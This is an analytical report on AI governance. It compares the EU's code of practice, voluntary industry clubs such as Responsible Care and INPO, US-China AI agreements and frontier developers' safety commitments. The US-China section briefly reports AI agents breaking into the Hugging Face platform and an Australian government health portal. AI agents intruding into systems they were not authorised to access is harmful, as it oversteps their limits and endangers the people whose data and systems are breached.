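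Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

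Several signatories had already published safety policies, so their signatures are weak evidence that the code changed their conduct. The penalty for Meta's refusal to sign was deliberately small, because a heavy one would have made the code compulsory in practice. The Act itself is a larger threat to Meta. Meta's turnover in 2024 was about $165 billion, so the maximum fine would be close to $5 billion, and it earns more than a fifth of its revenue in Europe.

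The US government has tried to protect American companies from European digital rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against putting more pressure on American technology companies. That spring the American mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter criticising the draft code. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Europe would have to reconsider its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

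This is issue linkage in reverse, since the company's home state is threatening to penalise the government that enforces the rules. The results so far are mixed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but many European companies had also asked for a delay. It did not propose postponing its powers over general-purpose models, and those powers took effect on schedule.

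The Commission has already enforced Europe's other digital laws, so they are a better guide to how Europe behaves under pressure. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under competition rules for large digital platforms. Apple's fine was less than 2 per cent of the legal maximum. In December it fined Musk's social network X €120 million under a different law. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. The Commission was evidently willing to fine American companies despite the threats, but the fines were too small to make any of them reconsider doing business in Europe.

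The Commission took thirteen months to reach its decisions against Apple and Meta and two years to fine X. By early December 2026, it had held enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models for four months. If a contested case against an AI developer also takes at least thirteen months, one that began in August 2026 would not end before September 2027.

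## Voluntary clubs of companies and what keeps members in line

The European code of practice for AI is backed by a law, but most industry codes are not. Some of these codes seem to have changed how companies behave, while others have mainly improved their members' image. One way to explain the difference is to treat each code as a club.

### The theory of clubs

A golf club offers something that many people can enjoy at once, but it can keep out anyone who doesn't pay. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) applies this idea to voluntary environmental programmes, whose members share a reputation. Customers and investors usually can't see how carefully a chemical company handles its waste, but they can see whether it belongs to a programme with strict rules. Members' main obligation in return for this reputation is to do more than the law requires.

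Suppose meeting the club's standard costs a company 6, and the shared reputation is worth 10 to each member as long as outsiders believe everyone meets the standard. An honest member gains 4, while one that secretly ignores the standard gains 10 by free-riding on the reputation others earn. If half the members do this, and outsiders learn how many but not which ones, the reputation might be worth only 5. Honest members would then lose 1 each and leave.

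Adverse selection makes this worse. A company with a bad record has the most to gain from a label that makes it look like its competitors, so it may be more eager to join than a company with a good record. Treaties have the opposite selection effect, attracting states that already meant to comply.

Potoski and Prakash list three remedies, which they call "swords": outside audits, publication of members' results, and sanctions. In the example, suppose auditors catch half the cheats and the club expels them. A cheat can still expect 5, which is more than the 4 an honest member earns. If those caught also lose 4, a cheat can expect only 3, which is less than an honest member earns. An audit may therefore achieve little unless a penalty follows.

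Fewer companies will accept strict rules, however. Companies that have invested in meeting a standard also have reason to fear that the organisers will tighten it. Customers and campaigners fear that the organisers will quietly relax it after the club has earned a good name. Potoski and Prakash suggest requiring a large majority for any change to the rules, which would reassure both groups.

### Responsible Care

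In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. The code on preventing pollution required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the late 1990s. Antitrust law also often restricts the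 penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked using the reports that American factories must file on their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size making similar products.

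Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly relative to the rest of the industry. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than 2. But when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. This test relied on the few companies that joined or left after the programme began, so it had little chance of detecting an effect.

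Adverse selection is a weak explanation for why members were dirtier. Most of them had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed, so they can't have joined it to hide behind the programme's label. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later. The evidence for free-riding is stronger, but the programme may have led campaigners to put more pressure on companies outside it. If those companies improved as a result, a comparison of members with non-members would count their improvement against the programme.

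From 2005 the association required members to have their management systems certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. The auditors checked whether a company had procedures for managing its environmental and safety risks, so a company could pass without cutting its emissions.

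The programme's early years look better when judged by accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents. Both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the estimate depends heavily on how researchers correct for the kind of company that joins.

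The results for accidents and pollution can both be right. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers have good reason to follow useful safety advice even when no one forces them, but much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A club that mainly spreads good practice should therefore do more to prevent accidents than to reduce emissions.

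The industry's reputation recovered in at least one respect. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the companies had set up their new institution. Investors may have thought members had become safer, which the accident figures suggest may be true, or cleaner, which is probably false. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that its members' safety record is almost three times better than that of the chemical business overall. But its members tend to be large companies, which may have been safer anyway.

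### ISO 14001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which sets technical standards for trade, launched the environmental standard ISO 14001 in 1996. By 2010, about 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had adopted it. Like Responsible Care, it regulates management rather than results. A plant must review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems. Companies may themselves declare that they meet the standard, but ISO encourages them to hire outside auditors, who return every year.

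Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, asked whether plants with a certificate obeyed the law better. They examined 3,709 American plants subject to federal air pollution rules, of which 151 had a certificate by December 2001. In 2000 and 2001 the average plant broke the rules 11.4 per cent of the time, or nearly three months out of 24. They estimated that certification reduced this by 7.7 percentage points, or just under two months, though the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1 and 14 points.

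Plants that seek a certificate may already be better run, so Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each plant was to join and then adjusted for it. The main version of this adjustment assumes that a plant's earlier emissions affected its later compliance only by changing how likely it was to join. They argue that air pollution rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than limit the amount emitted. That is reasonable, but inspectors might also pay more attention to plants that emit more, and so find more violations there. Another problem is that some plants may have received their certificates late in 2001, after most of the months in which certification was supposed to have improved their conduct.

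ISO 14001 had no obvious way to punish members that neglected the standard, but neglect could still cost them money. Ford required its suppliers to obtain a certificate, so a supplier that lost one could lose business. Regulators could already fine a plant for breaking air pollution rules, and an audit helped managers find violations before an inspector did. Responsible Care's outside audits were not linked to fines in the same way, because many of its members' high emissions were legal. This may be why similar audits seem to have improved compliance under ISO 14001 but not reduced pollution under Responsible Care.

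### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American electricity companies with nuclear plants realised that another accident at any one plant could end nuclear power for all of them. That December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

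The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each US nuclear plant roughly every two years, including experienced staff from other companies who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the rating from the public, but chief executives learn one another's results at a closed annual meeting. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, while a poor rating embarrasses executives in front of the peers whose opinion they value most.

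Poor ratings also cost money. The companies insure their plants through a mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law separately makes every operator help pay for a major accident at any other plant. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum contribution from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, so a company with four reactors could owe $252 million for an accident at another company's plant.

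INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut down a plant, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, by the late 1990s INPO had twice chosen to share its own assessment of a plant with the NRC, and in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO relied on the regulator, the NRC. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the owner's leaders, and the company's president and chairman soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the plant was losing money every day and could not reopen without the NRC's consent.

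Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from more than seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. Rees gives INPO much of the credit for the industry's improvement. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and a plant that shuts down less often sells more electricity. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. Both INPO and the NRC also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

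### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with support from the United Nations. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Each had 18 months to set targets for 2030 or earlier and had to report its progress every year. The alliance grew to more than 140 banks, including the six largest in the United States. It could not fine a bank that missed its targets.

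Its members showed early on that they would not accept much stricter rules. In 2022 a UN-backed campaign linked to the alliance tightened its criteria on fossil fuels. Several American banks reportedly threatened to leave because they feared lawsuits, and the campaign softened its wording. That October, 19 Republican state attorneys general began investigating the six American banks' membership. In January 2024 Texas barred Barclays from underwriting public bonds there after the bank failed to answer questions about its climate commitments.

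Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. Later that month Texas and ten other states sued three large investment companies, accusing them of using climate initiatives to hold down coal production in breach of antitrust law. Goldman Sachs left the banking alliance on 6 December, and Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had followed by 7 January. The largest Canadian banks left that month, and several Japanese banks soon after. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to drop the requirement that their targets be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway, and the alliance ceased operations in October.

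Political pressure best explains the timing. The alliance's rules did not change in the weeks after the election, but the banks could now expect hostility from Washington as well as from Republican states. The antitrust threat mattered too, but it can't be the whole reason, because the banks had stayed for two years after the attorneys general began investigating them. No court had ruled the alliance illegal, but a bank could decide that membership was no longer worth the legal bills without expecting to lose a case. Leaving also brought Wells Fargo an immediate benefit, because Texas then ended a review of the bank.

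Weak commitment explains why so few large banks resisted. The economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found in 2024 that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut lending to the sectors they targeted any more than other banks had. A bank that had changed little had little to undo when it left. Higher oil and gas prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine also made it more expensive to turn away fossil-fuel companies. Most of the American banks said they would keep working towards their climate goals on their own, but Wells Fargo abandoned its target for financed emissions less than three months after leaving.

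In this case, membership gave the banks more to lose by staying in the club, but not by breaking its rules. Stricter rules might have made the banks' promises worth more, but the 2022 dispute suggests many would have left sooner.

### What the successful clubs had in common

The table sets out four conditions that could explain the results.

| Club | Outside check | Penalty that costs money | Shared exposure to one member's accident | Role of the state | Result |
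|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None required | Expulsion, unused by the late 1990s | High after Bhopal | Threat of stricter rules | No faster cuts in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Audits of management | Possible expulsion | High | Many practices already required by law | No detectable gain from the audits |
| ISO 14001 | Yearly audits of management | Lost contracts for some suppliers | Low | Fines for breaking pollution law | Better compliance with the law |
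| INPO | Inspection by experts from INPO and other companies | Higher insurance premiums | Very high | Regulator able to close plants | Large improvement, with several possible causes |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | No compulsory outside audit | None | Low | Hostility from American states | No detectable cut in lending |

Outside audits were not enough to keep chemical companies in line. Shared risk was not enough either, even though the Bhopal disaster had damaged every company's reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This gives companies a reason to found a club, but each member would still prefer the others to do the expensive work. Shared risk helps more when it leads members to watch one another closely, as nuclear operators do.

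The two clubs with the clearest gains, ISO 14001 and INPO, combined outside checks with a possible loss of money and a government able to punish bad conduct. Customers, insurers and regulators imposed much of the penalty, which avoids some of the legal trouble that competitors face when they punish one another.

Four clubs can't show which of these conditions matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together. Companies also weren't assigned to the clubs at random, and those that expect to do well under inspection may be more willing to accept it. The table also leaves out some of INPO's advantages. It had few members, and in its early years most of them sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by regulators, so they lost little by helping one another. Chemical companies compete with one another for customers, as do banks and AI developers, so a member that spends more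 on safety or turns away a profitable borrower may lose business to another member.

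## What existing AI agreements ask of states

No agreement on AI legally prohibits the United States or China from building or using any kind of AI system. General treaties still apply, so a biological weapon designed with AI would violate the Biological Weapons Convention. But the agreements written specifically for AI consist of one treaty that neither country has ratified, several nonbinding declarations, and a few understandings between presidents.

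| Instrument | Legal status | United States and China | What it asks | Monitoring | Penalty | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Treaty | US signed but has not ratified; China outside | Keep AI consistent with human rights and democracy | Members' reports | None | Three months' notice |
| AI summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Not binding | Varies by summit | Broad aims and cooperation | None | None | No procedure |
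| REAIM texts on military AI, 2023–2026 | Not binding | Both in 2023, US in 2024, neither in 2026 | Principles for responsible use | None | None | No procedure |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | General Assembly resolution | US opposed the panel's appointment; China supports a leading UN role | Nothing about states' own conduct | Yearly report on research | None | Stop attending |
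| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Parallel statements | Both | Human control over nuclear use | None | None | No procedure |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Parallel statements | Both | Hold talks and set up a channel | None | None | Stop attending |

### A treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Among other things, states that join must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and give people a way to challenge harmful uses. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to enter into force. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. China took no part in the negotiations and can join only by invitation after the convention enters into force.

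The convention leaves out most of what a great power might want to do alone. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use, which would include much of the work at a frontier developer.

The duties in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures" of its choosing. This was a compromise with the United States and a few other countries that wanted to leave private companies out. The United States could therefore ratify the convention and go on regulating OpenAI or Google much as it does now.

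The convention required almost no change from the Biden administration. Six months before the United States signed it, the White House budget office had ordered federal agencies to assess AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced that order in 2025 but kept similar checks for "high-impact" uses. Ratification would have mattered more to a later president who wanted to drop the checks, because doing so would have meant leaving the convention or violating it.

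Signatories have a duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but that duty adds little here because this text has so many exemptions that its purpose would be hard to defeat.

### Who signed which declaration

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that governments should work together to understand the risks. Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU promised to work towards identifying the point at which a model's risks become severe. The United States signed that statement, but China attended without signing. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China both endorsed the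 New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which contained no concrete commitments.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have lost support from the United States and China. Both countries endorsed a general "call to action" in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed.

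Washington and Beijing have both endorsed three summit texts. Two of these were each the first and most general in their series, and the third contained no specific requests. Downs and colleagues would predict this of states that avoid commitments they might later regret, although seven summits are a small sample and the American government changed halfway through.

The United States also launched its own declaration on military AI in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. The declaration largely repeats existing Pentagon policy, so following it meant less change for the United States than for other governments.

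### Why governments refuse texts that do not bind them

Signing a declaration that has no legal force and no penalty should place almost no burden on a government. A government that still refuses may expect signing to create problems for it later, or it may dislike the content.

Britain said it did not sign the Paris statement because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. It wanted a text that did more, so fear of being constrained can't have been its main reason. The American position was less clear. Vice President Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, but the statement contained no regulation for American companies to obey.

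American officials have been more explicit about the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research and may not prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. Yet in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and lost by 117 votes to 2. Its delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, later wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

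Kratsios said he was worried about what such talks might become. If he meant it, at least one government expects a body without powers to gain some, which supports the view that weak regimes can matter later. But Trump's supporters also like him to reject "globalist" rules, so refusing may have helped him politically whatever the talks might have become.

The US administration that refused to sign the Paris statement and voted against the UN panel endorsed the New Delhi declaration in the same month as the UN vote. This suggests that it doesn't object to signing AI agreements in general, and a change of president can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that it checks what a text contains and who will follow it up, and signs when neither could cause it problems.

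The evidence on military AI is thinner. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoners' dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. This supports the view that states fear signing would put them at a disadvantage, but he was describing other governments' motives. Some delegates instead blamed poor relations between Europe and Washington. When China did not endorse the 2024 text, its foreign ministry said it would remain open and constructive and named no objection.

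China's signing of AI agreements is weak evidence that they constrain it, just as American refusals to sign are weak evidence that the United States is free of constraint. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. The UN bodies do not restrict China's military, and China already regulates chatbots at home more strictly than the United States does. It can therefore support these bodies while giving up almost nothing, and gain credit with developing countries.

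### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva the following May, and the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the conversation drifted into trade and politics because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The difference between the delegations may have been smaller than that, because the official list of Chinese participants includes the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator.

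On 16 November 2024, in Lima, the two presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's summary of the meeting included the same point. This was the only step they took in that period on a specific use of AI, and the two governments published no definitions or means of checking compliance.

The United States gave up nothing by agreeing to the Lima statement, because it had already promised more in its 2022 nuclear policy review. There it committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision. If an AI warning system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles and the president had six minutes to respond, an order to launch would still count as a human decision under the Lima statement,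 even though the system's false report was the reason for it.

The statement was newer for China, which had not made such a promise in public before. But Chinese leaders keep very tight control of their nuclear forces, and a machine that could launch missiles would take power away from them, so it is difficult to imagine Xi wanting one. The statement is useful mostly because each government now knows the other's official position and can refer to it if new evidence raises doubts. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

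### The dialogue and the incident channel

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that Beijing announced this before the White House formally did. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

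After Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month, both governments described what they had agreed. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), was the same in substance, with a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" and "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use the new name, but Xinhua still used "AI".

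The US-China agreement asks the two governments to talk and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The announcement also did not specify the channel's format, which institutions would be in charge or how they should respond, according to Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026).

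A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union specified when each government had to contact the other, which existing AI agreements do not do. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and to give advance notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

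A rule like that would also make it possible to measure the depth of an AI agreement. Suppose a country has ten serious incidents a year and its government would tell the other government about two of them anyway. A rule that required it to report eight would have a depth of six reports. The 2026 agreement does not require either government to report any incidents.

Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts with little supervision, breaking into computers in the other country. Elsewhere, hundreds of agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Australia later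 said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Neither government would lose much by ignoring the channel. The US and Chinese militaries agreed in 1998 to meet regularly about safety at sea and in the air. China broke off the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. China probably saw some use in the meetings, since it returned to them, but they stopped just when the risk of an accident had grown.

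The AI dialogue faces the same danger because it is part of the trade talks, and a quarrel over tariffs could end both. Being part of those talks might also protect it, since a government that wants a trade deal has a reason not to walk out.

### What November produced

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, and nothing in the September agreement prohibited it from doing so.

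Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent went further the next day, saying both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

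The promise would be easy to keep even if both governments had written it down, because people already order every major military operation. A general who approves an attack in the morning and lets drones choose a thousand targets in the afternoon could claim that a human was involved. The Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and Bessent presented the understanding as separate from the race for better AI. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human accountability in the American armed forces had not passed when Frudd (2026) described them in *Bessent*. They would bind the Pentagon more firmly than a conversation in Shenzhen, and Congress could pass them whatever China did.

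The US–China AI dialogue was due to hold its next session on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. It is unclear whether the session took place, and no result has become public.

### Whether shallow steps lead to deeper ones

Supporters of such steps can point to the ozone regime. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer committed governments to little more than doing research and sharing information. Two years later, they used it as the framework for the Montreal Protocol, which cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

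The incident channel could also be useful without restraining anyone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, according to aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue*. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, and the government that gives it loses only some secrecy. A government must know about an incident to explain it, so the channel gives each government a reason to demand reports from its own developers, which a stricter agreement would also need.

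Critics can answer that a shallow agreement lets leaders claim to have dealt with a problem. After Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", though neither government had published any. Before the September summit, he had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow, although he thought talks could still build confidence.

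The military AI summits support the critics, because both great powers dropped out as the texts grew more detailed. The ozone talks also had an advantage over the AI talks, because the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. Its present government believes that slowing AI development alone would let China take the lead. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this has little reason to let talks about incidents lead to limits on development.

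If the channel is a first step, Washington and Beijing should soon name the offices that run it, define a reportable incident and require their developers to report. But domestic incident reporting alone would be weak evidence that the channel had worked. Before Trump and Xi agreed on it, California already required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act contained a similar duty.

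## What frontier AI companies have promised and what they did

Companies set most of the limits on building and releasing frontier models themselves, because governments have agreed on so little. The companies began making joint promises in 2023, usually with a government as host, and many have also published their own safety policies. Some of these promises have since become expensive to keep, so they are a fair test of whether a voluntary regime can constrain a frontier developer.

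### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight others joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack powerful models before release to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). They also promised to protect each model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and report publicly on its abilities and limits. Other commitments included sharing information about risks and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

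The commitments had no deadlines. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues, according to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) pointed out that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The first seven companies' commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a model as powerful as the best existing one without being bound by them. For the September group, the White House changed the threshold to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

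In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included the large American developers and companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, such as China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. By February 2025 the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed 20 signatories.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would define how much severe risk the company would tolerate and how it would stay below that threshold. If the company could not stay below it, it would not develop or deploy the model. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* also reported this promise. The commitment is deep on paper, since keeping it could mean abandoning a product worth billions. But each company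 set its own threshold and judged whether it had crossed it, with no penalty for being wrong.

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had still not done so by late April 2024.

### What the scores measure

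Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check of the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company limits which employees can access a model's weights. They gave each company one point for every indicator they found documented in its own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

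These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't say so could score zero. The method can also be too generous, because companies earned points even for practices they would have adopted without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose whether they changed what they would otherwise have done, which would help show whether the commitments constrained them. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. They may have done well because they already had large safety teams, and some of the low scorers, such as Adobe, do not mainly develop models.

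In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve of the safety frameworks that companies had published around and after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost none of the companies specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, although the Seoul summit was supposed to commit them to stopping when a risk became intolerable.

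The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a wider scope. In December 2025, the institute's outside reviewers graded eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five some form of D. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, which is a reason for caution about the grades, but its ranking of the leading companies resembles that of Wang and colleagues, who used a different method.

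### When a policy starts to cost something

Companies have sometimes been late to publish even a framework, which takes a few people a few weeks. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August, after it had released a new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them. The other signatories did not penalize either company.

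Obeying a framework can be more burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological weapon. Its policy then required stricter safeguards, which it introduced. The safeguards used computing power and blocked some harmless questions from scientists, so the policy apparently affected the product. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had revised its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some of its own employees. The company followed its policy after making one part less demanding, as governments do when they write treaty rules to fit their own plans.

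### Promises that depend on rivals

Some frameworks allow for less careful competitors. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, writing that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

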